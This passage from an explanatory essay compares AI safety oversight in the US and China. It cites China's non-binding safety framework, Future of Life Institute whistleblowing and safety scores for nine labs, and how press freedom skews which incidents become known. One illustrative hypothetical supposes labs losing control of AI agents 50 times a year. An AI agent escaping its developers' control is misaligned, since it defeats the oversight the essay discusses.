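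Those powers mostly serve other goals, such as controlling content and protecting data. China's main AI safety framework covers catastrophic risks but is not binding. Companies helped to write it, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that its acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei. A recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law added no binding duties for AI developers either, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Officials could probably stop a dangerous model if they knew about it, but few rules require a lab to tell them about a model it uses only internally.

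The Future of Life Institute's scores offer a rough way to compare labs in countries with and without a free press. Its whistleblowing score runs from 0 to 10 and its overall safety score from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Country | Whistleblowing policy | Overall safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 5.7 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | US | 5.4 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | UK and US | 5.6 | 2.01 |
| Meta | US | 4.7 | 1.32 |
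| Z.ai | China | 0.0 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| xAI | US | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.0 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The four highest-ranked companies are all American or American-owned, which supports the case for openness. But xAI and Mistral rank below two Chinese companies even though reporters in the US and France can investigate them freely. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership. The scores also favor companies that publish more, because missing information about a whistleblowing policy counts as zero. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing section of the institute's survey, so its score might understate what its employees can do.

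Openness also makes American failures easier to count. Suppose an American lab and a Chinese lab each lose control of an AI agent 50 times in a year. If outsiders learn of 20 incidents at the American lab and two at the Chinese one, the American lab will look ten times as careless. Secrecy can also hide successes. If a Chinese engineer's confidential report led a regulator to stop a dangerous release, secrecy rules would probably keep the public from hearing about it.

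Even perfect records from both countries would not settle how much whistleblowers and reporters restrain US labs, because Chinese labs also operate under different laws and differ in their resources and the capability of their models. Settling it would require knowing how the same US labs would behave if they had no reason to fear exposure. The study of local newspaper closures came closer to this by comparing the same factories before and after their local newspaper closed.
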